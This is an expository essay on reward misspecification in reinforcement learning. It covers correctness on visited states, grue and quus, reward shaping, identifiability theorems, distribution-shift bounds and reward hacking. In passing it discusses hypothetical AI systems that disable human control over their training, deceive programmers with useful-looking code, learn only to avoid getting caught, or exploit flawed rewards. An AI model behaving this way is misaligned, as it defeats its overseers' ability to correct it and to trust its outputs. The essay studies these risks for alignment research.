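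Rohin Shah applies his classification to such systems by choosing a moment and treating everything the system learned from before that moment as training. After a disaster, he would choose the moment when the system began to carry out its plan. This keeps the classification well defined, but a good reward on later states may come too late. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* considers systems that can start a catastrophe in a few steps, for example by disabling human control over their training. Even very good feedback is then unlikely to be enough. Ngo also points out that a penalty may teach an advanced system only that people tend to catch that kind of misbehaviour, and leave its goal unchanged.

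A planning agent uses the reward even earlier, because it has a map of its environment and works out how much reward each route would bring before taking a step. Given reward A, it rates cell 7 as highly as cell 5, although nobody has ever been to cell 7. McKinney and colleagues used planning in the two-room experiment. They computed a near-optimal policy directly from the learned scores instead of training new policies by trial and error, so a false high score in the outside room could lead the policy there from the start.

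### A more capable agent can set a harder test

An agent's abilities partly determine which states it visits. Suppose a latched door separates cells 5 and 6 and opens only after three particular actions in the right order. An agent that never learns to open it visits only cells 1 to 5, and reward A is correct for that agent. A more capable agent opens the door, reaches cell 7 and collects +1, so A is incorrect for it, although neither A nor the designer's intention has changed. The test is easiest to pass for an agent that never leaves cell 1, for which 2,187 of the 6,561 reward functions are correct.

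A reward can therefore be correct for a weak agent and incorrect for a strong one. According to McKinney and colleagues' summary of *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, larger policy networks sometimes earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. This fits the claim but doesn't prove it, because those rewards may already have been wrong in states that the smaller networks visited. The larger networks may have exploited the same errors more thoroughly.

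A more capable agent doesn't always test the reward on more states. A quick learner may head straight for cell 5 and visit fewer states than a slow learner that wanders. In HalfCheetah, the first agents with the most training left the narrowest set of clips. The comparison is straightforward only when the stronger agent visits every state the weaker one does, plus others. A reward that is correct for the stronger agent is then also correct for the weaker one.

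Some researchers think it is fine to define correctness relative to a particular agent. A commenter on *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes that a reward is good enough if things would go well when "our actual AI" maximized it to the best of its abilities. The reward need not withstand an arbitrarily clever optimizer, because that AI's abilities will be limited. The commenter also has in mind schemes in which the AI helps people judge its work, which may be reliable only for that AI.

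This standard is stricter than visited-state correctness because it counts an exploit against the reward if the AI can use it, even if the AI never came across it in training. If the capable corridor agent could have opened the door but never tried, A is correct on its visited states but fails the commenter's test. Applying that test requires estimating what the agent could do, and the training record alone isn't enough for that.

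### Inferring the intention from the reward

If R* means "whatever the designer's reward function gives", then R equals R* in every state, visited or not, and every reward counts as correct, however badly written. Nobody proposes this definition, but it is easy to adopt by accident. For example, a designer who never recorded a reward's purpose may try to work it out from the code.

Inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour raises a similar problem. A commenter on *Outer vs inner misalignment* cites a folk theorem that every policy is optimal for some reward function, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good. If we don't restrict which goals we consider, we can therefore describe any agent as competently pursuing its goal, even one that walks into a wall. The commenter proposes considering only goals that seem reasonable, and Langosco and colleagues use their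 prior over goals for the same purpose.

Designers need to check the reward against a standard that can differ from it, such as a purpose they wrote down beforehand, a direct measure of success at the task, or the judgment of people who did not supply the training scores. McKinney and colleagues had such a standard because they knew the true reward and never gave it to the new agents. Without one, designers can't discover that a visited state has the wrong reward, and "correct on the visited states" means only that the reward matches itself there.

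### Actions not taken, and reasons not seen

Even with an independent standard, the training record alone doesn't show whether the feedback on visited states was good. Suppose the corridor's rewards depend on the action as well as the cell, and the agent can go left, go right or stop. An agent that always goes right and then stops in cell 5 receives scores for only five of the fifteen combinations of cell and action in the cells it visited. If each score can be −1, 0 or 1, the other ten can be filled in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways.

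Some of these missing scores matter when judging the feedback. A score of 0.6 favours an action if the alternatives would have earned 0.2, but counts against it if they would have earned 0.9. The programmers can answer questions about actions not taken more easily than questions about the human farms in Shah's quiz, because they have been in the situation and only need to imagine a different pull request.

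Judges who compare outputs answer some of these questions directly. In the formula that McKinney and colleagues use, the probability that a judge prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Adding the same amount to both totals changes nothing, so the comparisons carry information about differences in reward and none about its absolute level. Two learned rewards can then disagree on every number and still agree perfectly with the judges.

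"Good feedback" has more than one meaning, as the quiz showed. When programmers reward useful code that the system wrote to trick them, every such reward is a mistake if the system's reasons count, but none is if only its outputs count.

The difference matters because a reward that depends only on outputs cannot meet the stricter standard in general. Suppose the intended reward for useful code is 1 when the system is honest and 0 when it is deceiving people. A programmer who sees only the code must give both systems the same score, so at least one score is wrong. By the stricter standard, the deceptive system's reward is already incorrect during training, before any farm exists. This somewhat weakens the objection that correctness on visited states ignores later disasters.

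But the record of states, actions and rewards does not contain reasons, so somebody has to examine how the system reached its output. Shah observes that checking a system's thinking for deception then becomes part of providing good feedback, although researchers would traditionally call it work on inner alignment. He also mentions a standard for formally defined tasks, under which the judges must have noticed every problem that someone could have credibly demonstrated to a checker with limited computing time. Meeting this standard takes more than a quick look at the output, but it doesn't require direct access to the system's thinking.

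For most purposes, the output-based standard is the more useful meaning of visited-state correctness, because people can apply it with existing records. They should not present it as evidence about the agent's goal, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward. An agent that walks right and stops in cell 5 may be trying to reach cell 5 or going as far as a closed door allows, and its reward is the same in both cases.

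### Grue and quus

Philosophers studied the gap between finitely many cases and a general rule long before anyone applied it to rewards. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) explains that a thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

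One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a time. Goodman replies by defining "bleen" as blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue before t and bleen afterwards, so for them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. The logical form of the words therefore does not settle which to use. Goodman's solution is entrenchment, meaning that people are entitled to favour "green" when the evidence fits both words because they have used it in many more past predictions.

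Rewards R* and A are related in the same way as "green" and "grue". They agree in every cell the agent has visited and differ in cell 7. A learning algorithm also has to extend the record to new cells, and its inductive biases determine how it does so, as entrenchment does for people. But entrenchment depends on human habits of speech, which a network's biases need not match, so the network may not extend the record in the way its designer finds natural.

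Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports. Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, raised a different doubt, about what a person means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", where

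x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

All her past answers fit quus, so if she wants to go on using the word as before, perhaps she should answer 5. If she replies that she learned a general rule for adding, the sceptic can ask what she meant by the words in the rule. The sceptic allows her a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, but still claims that none of these facts makes it true that she meant plus. Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable".

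Neither puzzle shows that every reward is correct on visited states. Someone who says that 2 plus 2 is 5 is wrong whether she means plus or quus, and a blue emerald examined before t refutes both of Goodman's hypotheses. A finite set of cases excludes many rules but leaves many others that fit, as it did with the 27 functions in the corridor.

*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021) applies this kind of argument to machines. It holds that any rule or goal has an infinite, or at least unspecifiable, number of interpretations, so an advanced machine may find a valid one that people do not approve of. This claim is too strong for a reward written in code, because the computer will return a definite number for lava whatever the programmer had in mind. The uncertainty is about which reward the programmer intended and which goal the agent has learned.

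*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) extends Kripke's argument to language models. It compares a model's training data to a person's past uses of a word, and argues that success on a finite set of new examples doesn't establish that the model has learned the rule. It also reports that models which add almost perfectly within the number lengths seen in training collapse on longer numbers, "as the plus/quus problem predicts". But Kripke's argument doesn't imply this failure. It would apply equally to a model that added much longer numbers perfectly, because that model would still have given only finitely many answers. The collapse is ordinary evidence that the tested models had not learned addition.

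### Asking the designer

One natural definition of the intended reward in an unvisited state is the reward the designer would give if asked. The designer of the corridor never scored cell 7, but would have answered "−1" at once. Philosophers call this kind of account dispositional because it relies on how a person is disposed to respond, not only on how she has responded so far. Paul Boghossian's survey *The Rule-Following Considerations* treats Kripke's rejection of dispositional accounts as much more important and controversial than his point that past use alone is not enough. Kripke's sceptic has three objections to these accounts.

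Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also reach beyond what can happen. A fragile glass on Earth would break if struck near Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian answered that the glass could stay as it is and still break there, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody credits her with that ability now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* stress that, on this argument, dispositions to add such large numbers do not exist, rather than merely being unknown.

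The objection doesn't arise for the corridor, which has only eight cells, but it does for a system whose outputs are too long or complicated for people to understand. If a designer could never understand a million-step plan, there may be no fact about how she would have scored it. In that case, comparing R with R* for that plan makes no sense until someone supplies another standard.

People also make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 plus 19. If her dispositions determine what she means, then she means some operation other than addition, and 28 is right. The same problem arises if the intended reward is defined as whatever the judges would say. The judges can then never be wrong, and a reward copied from their answers automatically counts as correct. In Shah's story, programmers on the human farm would keep merging useless requests if given them,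 but few people would take that as evidence of what the programmers want.

One repair is to ask what the designer would say if she were well informed and under no threat, and had plenty of time. That is good enough for most questions about cell 7 or lava. McKinney and colleagues describe a similar approach in earlier work by Reddy and colleagues, where human judges assess hypothetical behaviour before any agent has tried it. But someone has to decide which conditions make a judgement trustworthy, and that decision relies on a standard separate from the designer's dispositions. The problem of finitude also remains if the ideal designer needs abilities that no human could have.

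The sceptic's last objection is that a disposition concerns what someone will do, whereas meaning concerns what she ought to do. If she means plus, she should answer 125, even when she is tired and would answer 5. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves such obligations. The contrast is easier to understand for rewards, because designers often look at a score they assigned and decide that, given what they wanted, it should have been different.

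Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues summarize it, relies on a community that corrects its members. An extension of a rule is right if it survives that correction, and no inner fact has to settle the matter in advance. Barman and colleagues note that a model facing a benchmark has no such practice, only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". A finished training record is also frozen. Designers who keep correcting a system can settle the reward for cell 7, but only once the agent has already made its first visit.

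## What the mathematics says about agreement on all states

Even if the designer could state the intended reward in every state, R would rarely have to match it exactly. Rescaling, as with the tenfold R* in the corridor, is one harmless difference. A less obvious harmless difference comes from reward shaping, which means adding rewards during training to guide the agent towards its goal.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

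Careless shaping changes which behaviour is best. Toryn Klassen's slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that has to pass through four states to reach a goal. Each step has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now has a reward of 2 and a step back still has a reward of −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this for ever. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded an agent for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

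The remedy is to charge as much for a step back as the designer pays for a step forward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, put this in general form. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives one step later counts γ times as much.

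To see why this is harmless, follow the agent along any path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later potential except the last. After n steps, the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states, the first term shrinks to nothing as n grows. Every path from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way. All policies lose the same amount, so their whole ranking stays as it was, including which policies are best. (If the task has a final state, its potential must be zero.)

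An example task has three states, X, Y and Z, where Z ends the task, and γ is 0.5. From X, the agent can go to Z directly or through Y. The potentials are Φ(X) = 2, Φ(Y) = 20 and Φ(Z) = 0.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| X to Z | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |
| X to Y | 0 | 0 + 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Y to Z | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |

Under the original reward, the direct route is worth 4 and the detour is worth 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Under the shaped reward, the direct route is worth 2 and the detour is worth 8 − 0.5 × 10 = 3. Shaping lowers both values by 2, the potential of X, so the detour is still better by 1. But the shaped reward differs from the original at every step, and has the opposite sign at the detour's last step, so it would fail any test that requires the two rewards to be equal.

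*Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that any change to a reward other than shaping or multiplying by a positive constant may make a worse policy look best, unless one assumes more about the environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result by showing that certain kinds of knowledge about the environment don't make any other added terms safe.

The guarantee covers the value of policies, not the course of training. Ng and colleagues recommended shaping because it can greatly reduce learning time. Suppose the potential of each state is the most reward the agent can get from there, which makes Φ(X) = 5 and Φ(Y) = 10. Each step of the detour then gives a reward of 0 and the direct route gives −1, so the agent can tell from the immediate reward that the direct route is worse. If training stops early, the original and shaped rewards may well produce different agents,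 although they have the same best policy.

### What evidence from one environment leaves open

Most theorems about how well evidence determines a reward come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an expert's behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016) separate two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

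Representational unidentifiability comes from the choice of units. Amin and Singh let the reward depend only on the state, and call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with those states. They prove that this happens exactly when the rewards become identical after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are equivalent, so no experiment on optimal behaviour can distinguish them, but it doesn't matter which is the "true" one. Their environments never end. In a task that the agent can end, adding a constant to the reward at every step does matter, because it gives the agent a reason to prolong the task or finish it sooner. A constant reward fits any behaviour, so no observation can exclude it, and Amin and Singh therefore require a method to succeed only when the true reward isn't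 constant.

Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards really differ but the expert would behave the same way under either one in the environment observed. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a small maze always takes the shortest path to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y is also rewarding, though less so, and lies on a shortest path to x. The agent's behavior in a second maze, with different walls, shows that y is rewarding. In a third maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives some idea of how the two rewards compare.

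Collecting more data in the first maze would not have helped. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what remains unknown even with unlimited data of a given kind. They treat a source of evidence as a function f of the true reward R*. A learner that sees f(R*) can't rule out any reward R with f(R) = f(R*), so the true reward is only partially identifiable. The ambiguity consists of all the changes to R* that don't change the value of f.

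They call a step possible if the environment allows it from the state where it begins, and reachable if the agent can also get to that state from a starting state.

| Evidence, in unlimited amounts | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact total reward of every complete path | Shaping with zero potential in the starting states; any change to unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states; any change to unreachable steps |
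| Noisy comparisons of fragments of paths | Any change to impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Positive scaling; any change to impossible steps; in some environments, other changes that keep the order of the rewards and which of them are zero |
| Paths of an expert who usually, but not always, picks the better action | Shaping; moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average; any change to unreachable steps |
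| Paths of an optimal expert who takes every optimal action sometimes | Any change that keeps the same best actions in the states the expert visits |

Oddly, noisy judges reveal more than perfect ones. The model assumes that judges make more mistakes when two fragments are close in value, so the frequency of mistakes measures the difference between them. If a judge prefers a single step to an empty fragment with probability p, the reward for that step is

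R = (1/β) log(p / (1 − p)),

where β says how reliable the judge is. With β = 1, a preference of 73% means a reward of about 1, and 88% means about 2. The empty fragment, which has a total of 0, fixes the absolute level that ordinary comparisons between clips leave open. It is hard to imagine a person judging such a pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on unlimited data.

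The corridor shows the difference between complete paths and fragments. If a locked door blocks the way to cell 8, steps inside that cell are possible but unreachable, so no complete path includes them. Learning about them requires comparing fragments, including one that begins behind the door.

We can infer a little about the reward in states an optimal expert never visits. If the expert could have walked on to cell 7 but always stops in cell 5, then cell 7 cannot be worth more than cell 5, though rewards of −1, 0 and 0.5 in cell 7 would all fit its behaviour. This inference requires the expert to know what cell 7 is worth. A trained agent that has never been past cell 5 may stop there out of ignorance, so we can't infer even this limit from its behaviour.

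Much of the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and colleagues find that most of these sources give enough information to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Noiseless comparisons are the exception, because they may rank three outcomes as best, middle and worst but don't show whether getting the middle one for certain is better than an even chance of the other two.

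### When the environment changes

Two rewards with the same best behaviour in one environment may have different best behaviours in another. Suppose a robot can wait, which earns 0, or push a box, which slides left or right with equal probability. Reward P is 1 wherever the box ends up. Reward Q is 10 if the box ends up on the left and −8 if on the right. Pushing earns 1 on average under either reward, so the robot should push, and an observer who sees only its choices can't tell P from Q. In deployment, the floor slopes and the box slides right nine times in ten. Pushing still earns 1 under P, but under Q it earns an average of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 8 = −6.2, so the robot should wait.

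There is no limit to how far apart such rewards can be. Let u be the reward for left and v the reward for right, and suppose we want pushing to earn 1 in training and −100 in deployment. The conditions are

0.5u + 0.5v = 1 and 0.1u + 0.9v = −100,

and the solution is u = 127.25 and v = −125.25. Skalse and colleagues prove that such equations always have a solution. For every action whose outcome probabilities change, one can choose any average reward in the new environment and find a reward function that produces it and that looks the same as the true reward in training. They conclude that behavioural data from one environment is too ambiguous to guarantee anything in a different one.

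The theorem allows rewards of any size, though, which makes small changes look more dangerous than they usually are. If the slope were so slight that the box went right 51% of the time, u and v would have to be 5,051 and −5,049 for the average reward for pushing to reach −100. A designer who knows that all rewards lie between −10 and 10 can be sure that this slope changes that average by at most 0.2. The strong form of the result also requires a reward that depends on where an action leads.

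Shaping preserves the ranking of policies under any change in the outcome probabilities, but not under a change in the discount factor. Suppose γ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the three-state example, with both columns of rewards unchanged. Under the original reward, the detour is worth 9 and the direct route 4. Under the shaped reward, the detour is worth 8 − 9 = −1 and the direct route 2. The two rewards ranked the routes the same way at γ = 0.5 but rank them in opposite orders at γ = 0.9, because the potentials cancel only at the discount factor used to build them.

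### Using several environments to identify a reward

An experimenter can deliberately change the environment to separate two rewards. Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter with complete control over where each action leads. To compare two states, she lets an agent in one of them either stay or move to the other. An optimal agent ends up in the state with the higher reward. She can test all the states in pairs at the same time, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. She finds the worst state in the same way.

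She then offers the agent a choice in each remaining state. It can stay there forever or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. She raises α if the agent prefers the gamble and lowers it if the agent prefers to stay. When the agent is indifferent, 1 − α is the reward of that state on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In the corridor, the agent would be indifferent between cell 1 and an even gamble on cells 5 and 7, so the reward of cell 1 is halfway between theirs.

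With eight cells, this takes three experiments to find the best cell and three to find the worst. Ten more narrow every other reward to within a thousandth of the full range. In general, recovering the rewards of d states to a precision of ε takes on the order of log(d/ε) environments. The procedure removes experimental unidentifiability and leaves only the choice of units undetermined. But it assumes a perfectly optimal agent, a reward that depends only on the state, and an experimenter who sees what the agent would do in every state, including those it doesn't enter. Amin and Singh call such complete control unrealistic.

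Amin and Singh therefore also study an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed set of environments, such as by placing walls in a maze. Their method picks the maze expected to eliminate the most candidate rewards. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The best method that used a single maze still had an error of more than 5, half the largest reward, in at least one square. Amin and Singh report that choosing a series of mazes was effective, but this cannot reveal a difference between rewards that doesn't show up in any of the available mazes.

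Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that two environments can be enough if the agent earns a bonus, weighted by a number λ, for being unpredictable. Such an agent's best policy takes every action some of the time and better actions more often, so its choices reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another.

One environment is still not enough. Let π(a|s) be the probability of action a in state s. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

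f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

produces exactly this policy, and v(s) is then the total value the agent can expect from s. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor with three actions per cell has 24 rewards. The probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so a policy supplies only 16 independent numbers, and eight remain free, one for each cell. An observer can't tell whether the agent likes an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads.

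A second environment with the same immediate rewards but suitably different transition probabilities or a suitably different discount factor fixes the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one non-constant potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same function. In the corridor, such a pair of potentials must satisfy 24 equations in 16 unknowns, so usually none exists if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

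Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows λ, the transition probabilities and the agent's exact policy, and that the agent follows the model perfectly. If the policy is estimated instead, the equations may be so sensitive that small errors in the estimate produce large errors in the reward. They also note that nobody can identify the reward of a state the agent can't reach, because it takes no actions there.

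More kinds of evidence from the same environment are a weaker substitute. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources with different blind spots always reduces the ambiguity, but most sources have similar blind spots. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a proposal in which a person and an agent act together so that the person can actively clear up the agent's uncertainty. It similarly observes that the reward remains unidentified as long as they share only one environment.

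### Judging a reward that already exists

All these theorems concern inferring an unknown reward from evidence. A designer checking whether a reward R is correct has a different problem, because she already has R and lacks only R*.

Checking the training scores therefore removes some of the ambiguity. An observer of behaviour can't tell P from Q, but a designer who intended P and reads the scores will notice the difference the first time the box stops and the robot receives 10 or −8 instead of 1. Shaping also changes individual scores, so either change can be detected if it affects a step that the agent took and somebody compared with the intended reward.

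The ambiguity about untaken steps also applies to unvisited states. Suppose a test takes as input the training record and the intended reward in every visited state, and outputs whether R is correct on all states. Let s be a state the agent never visited. Two designers could intend the same reward in every other state but different rewards in s. The test would receive the same input for both designers and so give the same output, but R can match at most one of their intended rewards in s. If the test ever outputs that R is correct, it must therefore sometimes be wrong. Running R's code on s doesn't help, because that gives R(s), not the reward either designer intended. More training helps only if the agent visits s.

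This argument depends on R* being free to take any value in s. If the designer knows that exactly one cell in the corridor should have reward 1 and all others 0, then finding the 1 in cell 5 tells the designer the reward in every other cell. That knowledge must come from outside the training record, and if it is wrong about cell 7, cells 1 to 5 will not reveal the mistake. Shaping makes a reward slightly harder to judge from the training record. An agent that went from X to Y and stopped would have received 8 instead of 0, which looks like a serious error. Whether it is harmless depends on the −10 for the step from Y to Z, which the agent never took.

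If R is a piece of code, computing it in new states is the easy half of the comparison. A program can quickly list all eight cells, or all 100 squares of a small maze with every action in each. Listing every state is impossible in much larger spaces, such as black-and-white images of 20 × 20 pixels, which allow 2⁴⁰⁰ states, more than 10¹²⁰. If the rule is as simple as CoinRun's, reading the code may be enough instead.

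The other half is R*, which usually can be obtained only by asking people. The gambles that Amin and Singh offer to an agent would also work as questions to a designer, and nobody would have to build the environments. But the logarithm in their result applies to the number of environments, each of which reveals the agent's choices in all states at once, while a person answers one question at a time. For the eight cells, the designer would need up to 14 comparisons to find the best and worst cells and 60 more to place the others to within a thousandth. For a million states, she would need about ten million. Practical tests therefore use only a selection of hypothetical states, and nobody can be certain from the results about the states left out.

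Her answers are also the kind of evidence about R* that Skalse and colleagues analyse, though people are rarely as consistent as the models assume. If she only compares complete paths, even perfect answers determine the intended reward only up to shaping. This doesn't matter if the designer needs only the right ranking of policies in the environment she asked about, but it does if she plans to use the reward with another discount factor or in an environment where the door to cell 8 is open.

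## How far agreement in training supports agreement in deployment

A reward is correct in deployment if its average error there is small. This doesn't require certainty about the intended reward in states that training left out, which nobody can have. If the agent meets much the same states in training and in deployment, a small average error in training limits the average error in deployment.

### A bound from frequencies

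Let D_train(s) be the share of training steps that the agent spends in state s, D(s) the share of deployment steps, and e(s) = |R(s) − R*(s)| the error of the reward there. Suppose that no state is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training, so that D(s) ≤ C × D_train(s) for every s. Multiplying both sides by e(s) and adding up over all states gives

Σ D(s) e(s) ≤ C × Σ D_train(s) e(s).

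The average error in deployment is therefore at most C times the average error in training. With a training error of 0.001 and C = 100, the deployment error is at most 0.1.

How large the average error gets in deployment depends on which states the reward gets wrong. If the reward is off by 0.001 in every state, the average error is 0.001 in both training and deployment, however much the state frequencies change. If the reward is off by 1 in a single state and right everywhere else, and that state makes up 0.1% of training and 10% of deployment, the average error rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

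One deployment state that never occurred in training removes the bound, because no value of C makes C × 0 positive. Reward A in the corridor has a training error of 0 and a deployment error of 0.5, all of it from cell 7. A designer who knows the range of the rewards can still get a weaker bound. If R and R* both lie between −1 and 1, the error in any state is at most 2. If a share q of deployment is in new states, those states therefore add at most 2q to the deployment error, or 0.02 when q is 1%. In the corridor, q is one half, so the bound is 1, which is too loose to be of much use.

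In a large state space, q is usually close to 1. A robot's camera rarely produces exactly the same image twice, so nearly every deployment state is new. The designer then has to group similar images and compare the frequencies of the groups. This works only if the reward's error is about the same throughout each group, which the designer can't check from the frequencies alone.

The largest ratio can also exaggerate a shift, since one rare state may determine it. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use an average instead. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains on the scores of a reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers. They prove that the error in the language model's average reward is at most

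√(1 + χ²) × √(Σ D_train(s) e(s)²), where χ² = Σ (D(s) − D_train(s))² / D_train(s).

Here a "state" is a prompt (the text a user types) together with an answer, and D_train is the distribution of the reward model's training data. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is zero when the two distributions are the same.

For example, suppose one state makes up 0.01% of training and 1% of deployment, and all the others become slightly rarer. Then C is 100, but √(1 + χ²) is only 1.41. If the reward is off by 0.001 everywhere, the first bound is 0.1 and the second is 0.0014. If the reward is off by 1 in the rare state and correct elsewhere, the first bound is 0.01, which is exactly the deployment error, and the second is 0.014. The second bound also fails if deployment includes a state that never occurs in training, because the formula divides by zero.

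Tang and colleagues split the coefficient into two factors, one for how much users' questions differ from those in the data and one for how much the model's answers differ. The factors multiply, so a factor of 3 for questions and 10 for answers gives a coefficient of 30. They also point out that the training error in their bound is measured against the target reward, which designers typically can't observe from people's comparisons.

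### From reward error to lost reward

A designer usually cares less about wrong numbers than about regret, the intended reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. Let J(π, R) be the average reward per step that policy π earns under R. Let π* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the best policy under R, which is the one a perfect learning algorithm would find. The regret of π̂ is

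J(π*, R*) − J(π̂, R*) = [J(π*, R*) − J(π*, R)] + [J(π*, R) − J(π̂, R)] + [J(π̂, R) − J(π̂, R*)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because π̂ is the best policy under R. The first is at most the average error of R in the states that π* visits, and the last is at most the average error in the states that π̂ visits. Regret is therefore at most the sum of these two errors. (If training stops at a policy that falls short of the best by some amount under R, that amount is added to the bound.)

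Regret can come from the reward's error on the best policy's path or on the agent's own path. Suppose again that the agent stops in one cell of the corridor and earns reward only for that cell. An agent trained on reward A may stop in cell 7. The error is then 0 on the best policy's path and 2 on the agent's own, and the regret is 2. A different reward wrongly gives 0 in cell 5 but is otherwise correct. An agent trained on it may stop in cell 6, where the reward is correct, and still have a regret of 1 because the reward undervalued cell 5, where the agent should have stopped.

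*Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (2026) proves a related result for an agent that plans with an estimated model of its environment. The agent's loss is at most a weighted sum of the errors in its estimates of rewards and of the effects of its actions. A perfect reward therefore isn't enough if the agent is wrong about where its actions lead.

If the reward's error is assumed to be small in every state, there is no need to compare how often states occur in training and deployment. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) makes this assumption in a bound on what it calls the rational risk gap. If the training reward is within φ of the reference reward for every state and action, the difference adds H(H + 1)φ to the bound over H steps. With φ = 0.01, that is 1.1 over 10 steps and 101 over 100 steps, so even a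 small error can make the bound useless for long tasks. The training record also cannot establish the assumption, which is close to assuming that the reward is correct in every state.

### Optimization changes the frequencies

The regret bound depends on the states that π̂ visits, and π̂ depends on R, so the designer can't measure C before choosing the policy. An agent that maximizes R goes to states where R is high, including those where R is high by mistake.

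Suppose an environment has 100 cells, and the intended reward is 0 in all of them. The reward function gives 0 in 99 cells but mistakenly gives 1 in the other. A designer checks the reward on an agent that wanders evenly through all the cells and finds an average error of 0.01. A new agent trained on this reward moves to the faulty cell and stays there. It visits that cell 100 times as often as the first agent did, so the average error rises to 1. With a million cells and one mistake, the check would find an average error of one in a million, but the trained agent's average error would still be 1.

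D_train therefore has to describe the states in which someone compared R with the intended reward. An agent trained by trial and error visits the faulty cell before training ends, so a check of the late training record would find the mistake. A reward model is harder to check, because people judge one set of answers and the model then scores many others. Tang and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the policy improves or drifts, reaches answers the reward model scores less reliably, and so amplifies the reward model's errors.

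Repeating the check on the trained policy helps with the error on that policy's path. It doesn't cover the other term in the regret bound, the error on the best policy's path, and the designer usually doesn't know what the best policy is.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking relative to a base policy. They call the designer's imperfect reward a proxy and the intended reward the true reward. They argue that a designer picks a proxy with some ordinary behaviour in mind, which the base policy represents. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive over the states and actions of the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

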